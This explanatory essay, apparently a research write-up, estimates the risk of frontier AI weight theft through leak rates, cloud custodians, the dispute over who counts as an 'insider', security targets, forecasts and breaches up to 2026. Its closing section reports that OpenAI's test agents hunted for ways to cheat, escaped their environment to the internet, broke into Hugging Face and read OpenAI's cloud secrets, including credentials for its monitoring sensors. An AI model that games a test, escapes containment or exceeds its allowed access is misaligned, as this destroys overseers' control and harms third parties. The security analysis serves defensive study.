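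The 0.1% rate may not apply to employees of closed companies. LLaMA's leaker broke Meta's terms by sharing a file that Meta was already sending to approved researchers around the world, whereas an employee who stole closed weights would risk a career and perhaps prison. On the other hand, no foreign agency is known to have paid or threatened LLaMA's holders, and an agency that bought a copy would not post it on 4chan. There is also no record of secret thefts to compare with the LLaMA rate. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, knew of no confirmed theft of a frontier company's closed weights by December 2025.

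After LLaMA leaked, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) predicted that leaks would be frequent, because weights usually fit in files of under 256 gigabytes that people can share easily and untraceably. Both reasons are now weaker for the largest models. Dean estimates that a frontier model in December 2026 will be 8 terabytes, over 30 times that size, and few individuals own the hardware to run one. Developers can also mark each copy so that leaks can be traced, as Google DeepMind does. These obstacles matter less to a state, which has the hardware and doesn't much mind being traced.

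These cases apply more directly to a closed company once it starts making exceptions, such as letting a customer that insists on it run the model on its own machines. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) warns that as more people get access, the risk of a leak can grow and its source becomes harder to identify. Marking each recipient's copy helps identify the source. For outsiders who need only a model's answers, the paper suggests an online interface, which leaves the weights with the developer.

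Anthropic used that kind of arrangement in April 2026, when it offered its Claude Mythos Preview model to about 40 companies. An unauthorised group gained access, and Fortune (2026) relays a report that the group had used the model continuously since its release. David Lindner, chief information security officer of the software company Contrast Security, told the magazine that thousands of people across the 40 companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. If "nearly inevitable" means 95% and "thousands" means 3,000, each user had about a 0.1% chance of letting someone in.

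His explanation may not fit this case. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through the systems of one of its own vendors, a route that could have existed regardless of how many people worked at the 40 companies. The group also could use the model but did not obtain its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access, which Meta could not do to anyone who had downloaded LLaMA.

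## Claude's weights on several companies' clouds

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, on their cloud services. Customers never receive the weights, but the computers that run Claude need them, so Anthropic places copies in data centres that other companies own and staff. The cumulative argument seems to fit this case well, because there are perhaps thousands of copies in many buildings, within reach of people Anthropic did not hire. Here "insiders" includes contractors and cloud companies' staff as well as Anthropic's own employees, except in Anthropic's policy, where the word's meaning is disputed.

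### Why one model needs many copies

A chip that runs a model needs weights in its own memory, because it uses them to calculate every word of an answer. A frontier model is too large for one chip. Dean's estimate of its size in December 2026 is 8 terabytes, about 42 times the 192 gigabytes of memory common on recent chips. Companies therefore split each copy of a model across a group of chips. A group can answer only so many people at once, so a company with more users needs more groups, each with a full copy of the weights.

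In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that its main models at the time (Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5) and its older commercial models ran on Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure, as well as its own direct service. It said that Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, ran on Amazon's separate clouds for secret and top-secret government work.

The list does not give the number of sites or copies. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, Oliver Habryka inferred that the weights are in a large number of data centres at each of the three companies, because the companies offer Claude in so many regions. The inference is reasonable, but a cloud can accept a request in one region and answer it in another, so the weights may not be stored in every listed region.

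Any estimate of the number of copies is a guess. If 500,000 chips served one model in groups of 50, there would be 10,000 copies. Both inputs are assumptions, and the calculations below use the result only as a round number.

### Whether cloud staff count as insiders

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks from its models, took effect in May 2025. It included a security standard called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers in scope included criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and internal employees, but "sophisticated insiders" were out of scope. The policy defined sophisticated insiders by access rather than skill, as insiders who had, or could request, access to "systems that process model weights". It did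 not specify whether an insider had to work for Anthropic.

Habryka published his post in November 2025, on the day Anthropic announced that Claude would also run in Microsoft's data centres. He argued that a senior executive at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could order the company's own espionage team to take the weights. The team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines, and it is very hard to protect a computer against anyone with such access. Since Anthropic had promised in its policy to protect against corporate espionage teams, he concluded that it was probably breaking the policy. He did not think the hosting itself was especially reckless, but he wanted Anthropic's policy and practice to match.

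Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the ASL-3 protections covered every cloud environment. Habryka then asked whether they would hold even if a cloud company's executives backed the theft. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered that the May 2025 update, which had excluded sophisticated insiders from ASL-3's scope, addressed the concern.

The longer reply came from someone at Anthropic whom the thread calls Holden, presumably Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy. He said the attack was out of scope and that "insiders" could naturally include people at other companies, as a US government definition suggested. He also doubted that cloud companies have teams whose job is to steal from partners.

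Habryka objected that, under this definition, the policy would not protect the weights from 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and the people he had asked had expected 50 to 100. Both figures are his rough estimates. Holden thought Anthropic's own staff would outnumber the outsiders who fitted the definition, and doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights.

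Habryka and Holden were counting different people. Habryka meant everyone who could reach a machine that runs the model, and the policy's phrase about "systems" supports his reading. Holden meant people with authorised access to the weights, and said that even after asking around he was not sure why the policy used different words. On Holden's reading, the policy still covers attacks by a technician who can touch the machine but has no authorised access to the weights. He had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against such people, though he said he did not know all the details. Habryka thought this unlikely. By the end of the exchange, Habryka estimated that hundreds of people, or perhaps only tens, had both the opportunity and the motive to get the weights.

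The change log reprinted in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) supports Habryka's narrow meaning of "insider". It justifies the exclusion partly on the ground that only a "relatively small number of employees" might be able to steal a model. That reasoning does not fit a group of 2,000 to 3,000 people, many of whom work for other companies. Habryka's evidence is weaker on the technical question of whether cloud staff could extract the weights.

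Habryka guessed that there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies has a team capable of such a theft, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur, argued with him on Twitter that there was about zero chance that Microsoft has a team attacking its own American customers. Hodak's reason was that the theft would be a felony and could send executives to prison. Habryka replied that Volkswagen had committed fraud over its cars' emissions with much less to gain.

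The 6% is the combined chance of an attempted theft across all three companies, whether or not it succeeds. It doesn't grow with the number of copies or technicians, because one executive's decision would set the whole team to work. Dividing it among 2,500 people would give each about a 1 in 40,000 chance, but that treats them as acting independently, when none of them would be making the decision.

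The dispute did not produce a clearer definition of "insider" either. Habryka had asked for an explicit exception for the big cloud providers, or at least a definition of the term, and Holden said he would argue for a clarification. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, in force from 8 July 2026, has no list of attackers and no definition of an insider in its main text. It commits Anthropic to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections but lets the specifics change.

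Anthropic now includes the list of attackers in its risk reports. The February report says the protections are meant to stop corporate espionage, and it excludes sophisticated insiders in nearly the same words as before. It still doesn't say which companies those insiders work for. According to a security blogger's commentary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the August report keeps the exclusion and says that no frontier developer can yet stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable states.

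In Version 3.4, Anthropic also recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly at RAND's SL4 once AI can automate AI research. It adds that companies bound by a credible common safety regime need not treat one another as threats to their weights. If the cloud companies joined such a regime, this exception would exclude the theft that Habryka described from the count, but not theft by a dishonest technician acting alone.

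### Copies and custodians

If each of 10,000 copies has an independent 0.01% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance that at least one is stolen is 63%. The risk can also be calculated by custodian, meaning an organisation or security team with its own staff and controls, such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Anthropic itself. (Amazon's classified clouds might count as another, though they hold a different version of Claude.) If five custodians hold the same 10,000 copies, and each has an independent 1% chance of losing a copy in a year, the chance that at least one of them does is 4.9%.

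Besides independence, the two calculations differ in the expected number of thefts a year, which is 1 in the first and 0.05 in the second. Spread over 10,000 copies, that is a chance of 0.01% per copy in the first and 0.0005% in the second. A chance of 0.01% sounds negligible for one server, and few people have a feel for how it differs from 0.0005%, but here the difference lowers the answer from 63% to 4.9%.

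A custodian's copies run the same software, use the same kinds of keys and have the same administrators, so whatever exposes one copy will often expose the rest. The table shows how much this matters if each of the five custodians holds 2,000 copies, each copy has a 0.01% yearly chance of exposure to a thief, and exposures at different custodians are independent.

| Copies at one custodian | Yearly chance per custodian | Chance for all five |
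|---|---|---|
| All independent | 18% | 63% |
| 100 independent groups of 20 copies that fail together | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| All 2,000 fail together | 0.01% | 0.05% |

The bottom row is as hard to believe as the top one. If all 2,000 copies fail together, the 0.01% has to cover every way into the custodian's systems, and no large company could honestly put its yearly risk that low. The risk of one copy is the wrong thing to estimate, because nobody records how often thieves get into individual servers. One can at least estimate a company's risk from how often thieves have got into similar companies.

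Counting custodians instead of copies also avoids overstating the risk as Anthropic adds chips. If Anthropic doubled the number of chips serving Claude in the same data centres, the yearly chance of theft calculated per copy would rise from 63% to 86%, but the real risk would hardly change because the guards, administrators and software would be the same.

Custodians can also fail together, because Anthropic supplies all of them with the weights and probably with some of the software that runs them. Suppose half of each custodian's 1% risk comes from a flaw common to all five and half from its own weaknesses. The total risk then falls from 4.9% to 3.0%.

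Differences between custodians can matter more than their number. Adding a fifth custodian with a 1% risk to four others with the same risk raises the total from 3.9% to 4.9%, but adding one with a 5% risk raises it to 8.7%. Habryka suspected that Microsoft's data centres were substantially less secure than Amazon's or Google's, though he said he was not at all confident of this. In August 2026 Anthropic gave a similar general reason for expecting protection to become harder. It is adding computers at providers whose security is at different stages of maturity, according to ai.rud.is.

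Anthropic also expects the incentive to steal weights to rise as it blocks easier ways to exploit its models, such as training a rival model on Claude's answers. That would simultaneously raise the risk at every company that holds the weights, however many copies it has.

### What extra copies do add

Each new building that holds a copy adds guards, technicians, repair contractors and hardware deliveries. Suppose a custodian's 1% risk consists of 0.8% from its central systems and 0.02% from each of ten sites. Opening another forty sites would raise the risk to 1.8%, so having five times as many sites would not quite double it. If most of the risk came from the sites themselves, it would grow almost in proportion to their number.

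New sites also mean more people. The table applies three possible shares of compromised employees to Habryka's two headcounts, assuming employees are compromised independently of one another. The top row uses Dean's figure for privileged staff at an AI lab, and the middle row uses the share of Los Alamos staff who were known spies.

| Share compromised | 50 to 100 people | 2,000 to 3,000 people |
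|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 22% to 39% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 5% to 10% | 86% to 95% |
| 0.001% | 0.05% to 0.1% | 2% to 3% |

These are the chances of having a spy, not of losing the weights. Neither of the higher rates was meant for data-centre technicians, who know few research secrets and may not know which machines run Claude. An agency has less reason to recruit them than to recruit a researcher. But if it wants only the weights and the machines are poorly protected, a technician may be more useful.

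Some copies are not covered by the usual controls. Staff may make one for a test or a move between clouds and forget to delete it. Anthropic had released 19 models by February 2026, and each could have left such copies behind. A forgotten copy is best counted as a separate custodian, because nobody maintains the controls around it. Anthropic tries to prevent this with technical rules that block writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter.

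Extra copies can lower the risk of theft if they are decoys. In 2024 Anthropic planned to deploy fake model weights that would raise an alarm if an intruder touched them. If nine out of ten apparent copies were decoys, a thief who picked one at random would have a 90% chance of setting off the alarm.

### When layers of defence fail together

As with RAND's eight layers, a common cause of failure can make the controls on each copy much weaker than they look. If three controls each fail 10% of the time and are independent, all three fail together only 0.1% of the time. But if each fails only when a thief takes over the same administrator account, which bypasses all three, they fail together 10% of the time.

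A similar failure occurred at Anthropic, though it involved dangerous biological information and not weights. According to ai.rud.is, the filters that block such information were off from May 2025 to April 2026 for about 50,000 people who worked for Anthropic's human-feedback vendors. The same setting also turned off the record of what the filters would have flagged, so nothing from this traffic reached the reviewers. A later check of saved transcripts found no evidence of worrying misuse. But multiplying the chance that the filters fail by the chance that the reviewers miss the failure would have given far too low a figure for both happening together.

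The number of layers also depends on the attacker. Anthropic lists ten notable controls on its weights. Four of them are hardware security keys, a list of approved devices, hourly logins for privileged accounts, and a rule that rejects requests from unapproved network locations. These help against an outsider with a stolen password, but much less against an employee with a valid key and an approved laptop. Stopping that employee depends on other controls on the list, such as monitoring and approval by a second employee.

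Requiring a second person's approval is a strong protection if the two people are independent. If 0.5% of employees are compromised, the chance that both the requester and the approver are compromised is 0.0025%. The chance is higher if spies bring in their friends, as the Cambridge recruits did. An honest colleague who approves every request without reading it adds no protection.

### Fewer copies, encrypted computing and limits on outgoing data

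RAND advises AI companies to keep all copies of their weights on a limited number of closely monitored systems and to let fewer people access them. This advice is more about who holds the weights than how many copies exist, since ten thousand copies behind one good set of controls are safer than ten copies on ten researchers' laptops.

Storing data with several companies usually protects it from loss, because a fire or breakdown at one leaves the other copies intact, but it also makes theft more likely, because a thief needs to succeed at only one. If each company has a 1% yearly chance of theft, going from five companies to two lowers the total yearly risk from 4.9% to 2.0%. The reduction is smaller if thieves then concentrate on the remaining two.

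A company that sells its model through three clouds can't centralise every copy of the weights. RAND notes that commercial models have to be available online, which limits how far a company can isolate them. Backups and research copies are easier to centralise than the copies that serve customers.

Access is easier to cut, because most uses of a model do not require anyone to read the full weights. In 2024 Anthropic planned to give researchers tools that work without direct access to the weights. It also planned to replace permanent high-level access with temporary access that a colleague must approve.

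Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted in storage and on the network. Protected hardware decrypts them with a key that a separate service releases only after the machine has proved it is running approved software. A copy is useless without its key, so forgotten backups and most data-centre staff add little to the risk of theft, which then comes mainly from the people who control the keys and the approved software. If 0.1% of people are compromised, replacing 3,000 people who can reach usable weights with 20 who control the keys cuts the chance that at least one of them is compromised from 95% to 2%.

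The hardware then becomes a common cause, because machines of one type share a design and a single flaw could weaken the protection of every copy they hold. Using several types of chip would avoid this but would give thieves more designs to search for flaws.

It is unclear how much of this protection Claude already has. A commenter on Habryka's post described Amazon's Nitro system, which is designed so that no Amazon employee can read customers' data. The security firm NCC Group had examined Nitro and found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claims. Habryka answered that data-centre hardware still can't withstand someone with unlimited physical access. He also cited an Anthropic paper on the protections that encrypted computing would need, and said most of them were not yet standard practice.

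The outside review is better evidence than Habryka's general impression, at least about ordinary staff. The review is less relevant to the case he had in mind, in which a cloud company's own management turns against a customer. It also covers only Amazon, and the weights are no safer than they are at the least secure company that holds them.

Limits on outgoing data can help even if they are far looser than Nevo's 100 bits per second. Sending 8 terabytes out of a data centre takes about a week at 100 megabits per second and two years at 1 megabit per second. Anthropic uses such limits to make the theft of multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect. They work against insiders as well as outsiders, because someone with authorised access still has to send the same amount of data. The limit should apply to all sites together, so that opening a new one does not increase the total allowance,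 and nobody should be able to raise it alone. Where a cloud company's staff run the network, encryption has to protect the weights from them.

Cumulative probability also favors the defender when the transfer is slow. If monitoring has a 1% chance of detecting the transfer each day, a thief who needs a week has a 93% chance of finishing undetected, while one who needs two years has a chance of less than 0.1%. This calculation too assumes independence, here between days. If a blind spot in the monitoring hides the transfer on the first day, it will probably hide it on every other day.

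## Security targets set for two months or two years

No company can promise that nobody will ever steal its weights, so people who set security targets tend to state a chance of holding out for some period. One well-known target covers two months and another two years, while public forecasts cover anything from a few months to five years. A yearly chance puts them on one scale. If the chance of theft over d years is q, and the yearly theft rate is constant, the chance of theft in any one year is

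1 − (1 − q)^(1/d).

For example, a 10% chance over two years is about 5.1% a year.

### The two-month standard in AI 2027

In the supplement to AI 2027, Dean adds numbers to RAND's security levels. A company reaches a given level for weights if it has a 95% chance of stopping attackers of the matching grade from stealing a frontier model in under two months.

An attacker who starts a new attempt every two months makes six a year. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds in a year is 1 − 0.95^6, or 26%. That chance rises to 46% over two years and 79% over five. A company could meet the standard the whole time and still have a better than even chance of losing its weights within two and a half years.

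Converting the standard into a yearly probability requires an estimate of the number of attempts, which Dean doesn't give. Under the RAND definitions that Dean uses, an OC4 operation lasts about a year and an OC5 operation several years. At a 5% chance of success per attempt, an agency that makes one attempt a year has a 23% chance of succeeding within five years. A state might also run several operations against the same company at once, and twenty independent attempts in a year would give it a 64% chance.

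The two months appear to limit how long the copying takes. Dean lists how fast a thief would have to move the data, and copying the 10-terabyte model of April 2027 at 5 terabytes a month takes exactly two months. If that reading is right, a theft that takes three months doesn't count against the standard, so a company could meet the standard just by slowing its outgoing connections. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain closes many of its fast connections after China steals a model. AI 2027 calls this "3-month SL4" because copying the next model would take more than three months. Slower copying gives the company's monitors more time to notice a theft, but a patient thief may still finish.

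### Two years, and whether anyone could achieve it

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, proposed a stricter target in a LessWrong discussion. He had written that developers will need "state-proof" security once AI speeds up AI research tenfold. When another commenter objected to the term, he said he meant that even a top-priority Chinese effort should have an 80% to 90% chance of failing to steal the weights within two years. He thought RAND's SL5 roughly matched this.

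His definition allows a 5% to 11% chance of theft a year. Over two months, that is 0.9% to 1.8%, compared with the 5% per attempt in Dean's standard. Over five years, though, a company with "state-proof" security could have a 23% to 43% chance of losing its weights.

The anonymous commenter who had objected, jbash, replied that no measures would give even 80% protection for two years, "short of just not creating the target". According to jbash, RAND's measures don't address many standard spying techniques, and nobody would adopt them in full because they require isolated networks and strict control over suppliers. jbash had worked in formal security and had often told organisations what a high level of assurance would require. They usually refused, then adopted a much weaker substitute and pretended it was equivalent.

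Part of the disagreement was about the attacker. jbash had taken "top priority" to mean one of the entire Chinese state's three main goals, as important as its own survival. Greenblatt replied that he meant one of China's three highest-priority cyberattacks in a given year, which corresponds to RAND's OC5. jbash accepted the correction but still thought it unreasonable to expect to protect "a file that's in use" against such an operation for two years.

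The condition "in use" matters because a company could lock an unused copy in a vault. A model that answers questions or does research has to sit in the memory of working computers, which need software, network connections and staff.

jbash's claim is also less extreme than it sounds. Protection below 80% over two years means a yearly chance of theft above 10.6%. If the true figure were 15%, jbash would be right, yet the company would still have a 72% chance of keeping its weights for two years. Neither writer offered data on how often operations of this size succeed, so the exchange can't tell us whether the yearly chance is nearer 10% or 50%.

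The point about adoption has more support. The speaker in *Security* said that AI labs were not on track to have even the option of deploying SL5. At the Berkeley workshop in November 2024, 17 of the 27 people who answered Dean's poll agreed that no AI company would successfully implement SL5 for its weights without legal pressure and government help. Five disagreed.

When asked for a better strategy, jbash favoured preparing for the consequences of theft. But jbash doubted that companies would do this either, because they would first have to admit that their defences will probably fail.

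### Forecasts of theft before 2030

In the same poll, 21 people (78%) agreed that a state would "most likely" steal frontier weights before 2030. The 78% is a share of people, not a probability of theft. If "most likely" means a chance above 50%, each of those 21 people implied a yearly chance of more than about 13%. Treating 78% as the probability of theft would double that yearly figure to 26%. The group's average forecast could have been below 50%. If the 21 who agreed thought the chance was 55% and the other six thought it was 20%, the average was 47%.

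In Metaculus' *Will the model weights of any AI system developed by a frontier* (2024), forecasters estimate the probability that the weights of "any AI system developed by a frontier AI lab" will be "stolen or leaked before January 1, 2030". In December 2024 six people had answered, and their median forecast was 57%, or about 16% a year. The page also showed 65%, which would be 19% a year, but that was the forecasters' median guess at what the crowd would say. By October 2025, when Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* listed the question, seven people had answered and the median forecast was 68%. With just over four years left, that is about 24% a year.

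Six answers are weak evidence of what a larger group would say. If the six people were a random sample of similar forecasters, there would be a 97% chance that the whole group's median lay between their lowest and highest answers, but only a 78% chance that it lay between the second lowest and second highest. Metaculus also gives recent answers more weight, according to its *FAQ*, so one newcomer can move a small group's median a long way. When Metaculus and FLI (the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk) published forecasts from groups of five or six people, which included professional forecasters and subject experts, they warned readers that the numbers had "low to moderate resilience".

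The question also covers much more than espionage. "Any AI system" could include an old or minor model, and "leaked" could include a customer posting a file online. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which someone irreversibly leaked one of the most capable models of its time. But a theft that nobody discovers would not make the answer Yes. The 68% therefore can't be used as an estimate of the chance that a state steals frontier weights.

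The play-money Manifold market *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of* concerns a narrower event. It resolves Yes if Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses before 2027 that it suffered a cyberattack and believes the attackers stole the weights of a proprietary model. In May 2026, with about seven months to go, the price was 41%. If the rate of such events stayed constant, the probability would be 60% over a year and 99% over five years.

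It would be strange if a theft that a company detects and admits were so much more likely per year than a theft or leak of any kind. The simpler explanation is that the market was thin, since a single bet of 78 units of play money moved the price from 43% to 40%. The automated trader that placed the bet estimated the chance at 18%, which converts to 29% a year. Traders may instead have expected an unusually dangerous 2026.

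| Target or forecast | As stated | Chance of theft in one year | In five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean, one attempt a year | 5% per attempt | 5% | 23% |
| Greenblatt, 90% protection | 10% in two years | 5% | 23% |
| Greenblatt, 80% protection | 20% in two years | 11% | 43% |
| Metaculus, December 2024 | 57% in five years | 16% | 57% |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | 68% in just over four years | 24% | 74% |
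| Dean, six attempts a year | 5% per attempt | 26% | 79% |
| Manifold, May 2026 | 41% in seven months | 60% | 99% |

Some forecasts can't meaningfully be converted into a yearly rate of theft. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. That September, 14 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 7% chance of confirmation before 2027 that the agents had also taken OpenAI weights. Any such theft would already have happened, so the deadline applied only to its confirmation.

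### Whether the yearly rate stays constant

Every conversion in the table assumes that the yearly chance of theft never changes. Suppose instead that the chance is 30% in the first year and halves every year, to just under 2% in the fifth. The chance of a theft within the five years is then 48%, whereas applying the first year's chance to all five years would give 83%. If the same five chances came in reverse order, starting at just under 2%, the five-year total would still be 48%, but extrapolating from the first year would give only 9%.

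Dean expects defences to improve quickly. In the forecast, OpenBrain goes from security level 3 (SL3) for weights in December 2026 to SL5 a year later, with the government treating the work as a top priority. But 15 of 27 people Dean polled rejected the idea that reaching SL5 would take under six months, even if AI security were the government's first defence priority and had a budget above $100 billion. In January 2025, ten people put the chance that OpenAI's planned Stargate data centres, or a cluster of similar size, would meet SL5 before 2028 at 41.5%. Dean raised this figure because AI develops faster in the scenario.

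Attackers improve too. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority*, published by The Cipher Brief, cites the security company CrowdStrike's finding that China-related hacking rose 150% in 2024. If attempts on an AI company also grew to two and a half times their earlier level while its defences stayed the same, a 5% yearly chance of theft would become 12%. However, CrowdStrike's figure covers many industries, and some of the rise may come from better detection.

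An attacker can also learn something from a failed attempt, such as how the network is laid out or which alarms go off. If the first attempt has a 5% chance of success, the second 10% and the third 20%, the chance that at least one succeeds is 32%, compared with 14% if all three had a 5% chance. But if the company notices a failed attempt and fixes the weakness it revealed, the next attempt may be less likely to succeed than the first.

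AI helps both attackers and defenders learn faster. In *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry's safety body, reported that AI agents can find previously unknown software flaws on their own, and described this as the continuation of a long trend rather than a sudden jump. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws in their own systems. In *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, the Washington think tank CSIS urges organisations to strengthen their defences within months. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) treats which side gains more as a central question, but warns that the available tests of AI's hacking and defensive skills are still limited.

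Even if AI eventually helps attackers and defenders equally, the risk of theft depends on which side gains first. Suppose a company's theft rate is 0.05 a year, but rises to 0.6 a year for six months while attackers have a new AI capability and defenders have not caught up. Those six months add 0.3 expected thefts, more than the 0.225 from the other four and a half years. The five-year chance of theft is 41%, but an estimate based only on the calm years would put it at 22%.

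AI also complicates targets such as Dean's, which define each security level by the attackers it stops. If good AI tools made criminal gangs as capable as a state agency's ordinary team, a company that used to stop such gangs might no longer be able to, even though its own security had not changed.

### Attempts that are not repeated

The long-run figures rise steeply only if attackers keep trying. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, an agency that tries once and gives up has a 5% chance however many years pass. Five attempts raise the chance to 23%, and thirty raise it to 79%.

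One reason to expect fewer than thirty attempts in five years is that attacks use up scarce resources and do diplomatic damage, as Amodei told Patel. Another is that a discovered theft can prevent the next one. Banerjee suggests in *Dave Banerjee's Shortform* that a thief who uses a stolen model openly might get only "one chance", because labs would tighten their security afterwards. He adds that he wouldn't be surprised if attackers had many chances, since security is hard.

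This response requires someone to notice the theft. Ten of Dean's respondents put the chance at 47% that the US government would learn within a month if a state stole frontier weights in 2027. If nobody notices, nothing prompts the company to tighten its security, and the thief can use the same route to go after the next model. An attacker also loses much less from a failed attempt that goes unnoticed than from one that is exposed, and so is more likely to try again.

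### What uncertainty about the rate does to the total

Nobody knows a company's yearly chance of theft. As with the chance per employee, putting the average of the possible values into the formula makes the total too high. Suppose the yearly chance is equally likely to be 1% or 30%. The average, 15.5%, would give a 57% chance of theft within five years. The correct figure is 44%, the average of the five-year chances at those two rates, 4.9% and 83%.

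The total is lower because the high rate adds most of its risk in the early years. A company with a 30% yearly chance of theft has probably lost its weights by the end of the second year, and later years can add little to the chance of at least one theft. The chance of avoiding theft for T years is (1 − p)^T, which is a convex function of p when T is more than 1, so the average of this chance across the possible rates is at least as high as the chance calculated from the average rate. The gap is zero for one year and widens after that. Over twenty years, the correct chance of theft is 59%, while the average rate would give 97%.

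The same effect distorts conversions from several years to one. Converting the 44% at a constant rate gives 11% a year, but the chance in the first year is 15.5%. The table's yearly figures for long forecasts may therefore be too low for the first year, and its five-year figure for a seven-month forecast may be too high. Each year without a theft makes the lower rate more likely, provided that someone would have noticed a theft.

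Dean's 95% is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, in which case the chance of at least one theft in thirty attempts is 79%. It could also mean that one company in twenty has a serious flaw that lets any attacker of that grade succeed, while the other nineteen can resist every attempt. The chance of theft would then be 5% whether there was one attempt or thirty. Either case would meet the standard, and a real company probably falls somewhere between them.

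Uncertainty about the yearly chance of theft lowers the cumulative probability only compared with using the average yearly chance. It raises the probability for a sceptic whose best guess is 1% a year. That guess alone gives a 5% chance of theft within five years, but if the sceptic accepts a one in ten chance that the yearly figure is 30%, the five-year chance rises to 13%.

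## Breaches at AI companies up to December 2026

Forecasts of theft differ so widely partly because nobody has a confirmed case to calibrate them against. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and no such case has become widely known in the year since. (Authorised users leaked LLaMA and Mistral's model, so those cases don't count as thefts.)

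Intruders have reached other things, including Microsoft's email systems. The table lists the main known breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic. Here "insiders" includes contractors and the staff of vendors and cloud companies.

| Date | Company | Route in | What the intruders reached | What is known about weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | OpenAI | A hacker, by an undisclosed method | Staff discussions of AI designs | The hacker reportedly did not enter the systems that house the AI |
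| April 2026 | Anthropic | A vendor's systems, with a contractor's help | Use of Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic saw no evidence of an effect on its core systems |
| May 2026 | OpenAI | Tampered open-source software | Two employees' devices and some credentials | OpenAI found no evidence of compromised intellectual property |
| July 2026 | OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI's own AI agents, during a test | Hugging Face's servers and 956 secrets in OpenAI's cloud | OpenAI has not said whether the agents reached weights |

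### Three breaches by people

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where employees discussed their latest technology. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times article, relies on two people who knew about the incident. They said the hacker took descriptions of algorithmic secrets but no weights.

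OpenAI told its staff about the breach in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. Its executives reasoned that the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners and was probably a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The public found out in July 2024. The case shows that a leading AI company can know about a breach for more than a year without announcing it, though OpenAI might have treated a theft of weights differently.

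In April 2026 an unauthorised group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced the model. Fortune describes the group as a handful of users in a private Discord chat, one of them a contractor. Bloomberg first reported the access two weeks later, on 21 April. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) adds that the group did not use the model for cybersecurity. According to The Next Web, Anthropic had no evidence that the access extended beyond a vendor's systems. The case is a reason to include vendors' staff when counting insiders, since one contractor apparently helped several outsiders gain access.

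In May 2026, attackers reached two OpenAI employees' devices by tampering with TanStack, a widely used open-source library, according to ARY News' *OpenAI says no user data breached after security issue with open-source library* (2026). They took a limited number of credentials from code repositories. The attack did not depend on a disloyal insider. Several companies may use the same library, so one attack of this kind could cause breaches at more than one of them.

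### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 the intruders were AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran the test in a closed environment and turned off some of its usual safeguards. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. The agents looked for ways to cheat and reached the internet through flaws in an internal service that supplied software packages. They also found login details that other people had left exposed online.

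Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI says in its technical report that the intruders ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models on its site, according to The Record.

The events of 19 July are more relevant to weight theft. That day, agents gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's own cloud and read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that these included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security-monitoring tool. An intruder with these credentials may be able to weaken monitoring as well as access controls.

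OpenAI does not say in its report whether any of the secrets gave access to weights, or whether the agents copied any weights. By 23 July it had locked down the weights of the main models involved. It then moved them to restricted storage, removed the copies in their original locations and began changing their encryption keys. In an update to its public statement, OpenAI (2026) described the research model behind most of the attack as "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" from research access. A careful company would take these steps whether or not anyone had copied the weights, so they are weak evidence about whether anyone did.

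There are some reasons to think the agents did not take weights:

- They wanted to pass a test, and a copy of a model would not have helped them.
- The largest file whose size OpenAI gives was 731 megabytes. An 8-terabyte model is about 11,000 times as large.
- OpenAI began stopping the test less than three hours after the agents read the secrets. Copying 8 terabytes in that time would take a connection of more than 6 gigabits per second.

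The third reason is weaker than it looks, because agents had also held administrator access to the package service for about nine days from 26 June. It is not publicly known whether they could have reached weights from there.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an outside review, did not cover this question. It studied the agents' conduct up to 13 July, and the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure was outside its scope. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate its main findings, but it was acting as OpenAI's adviser.

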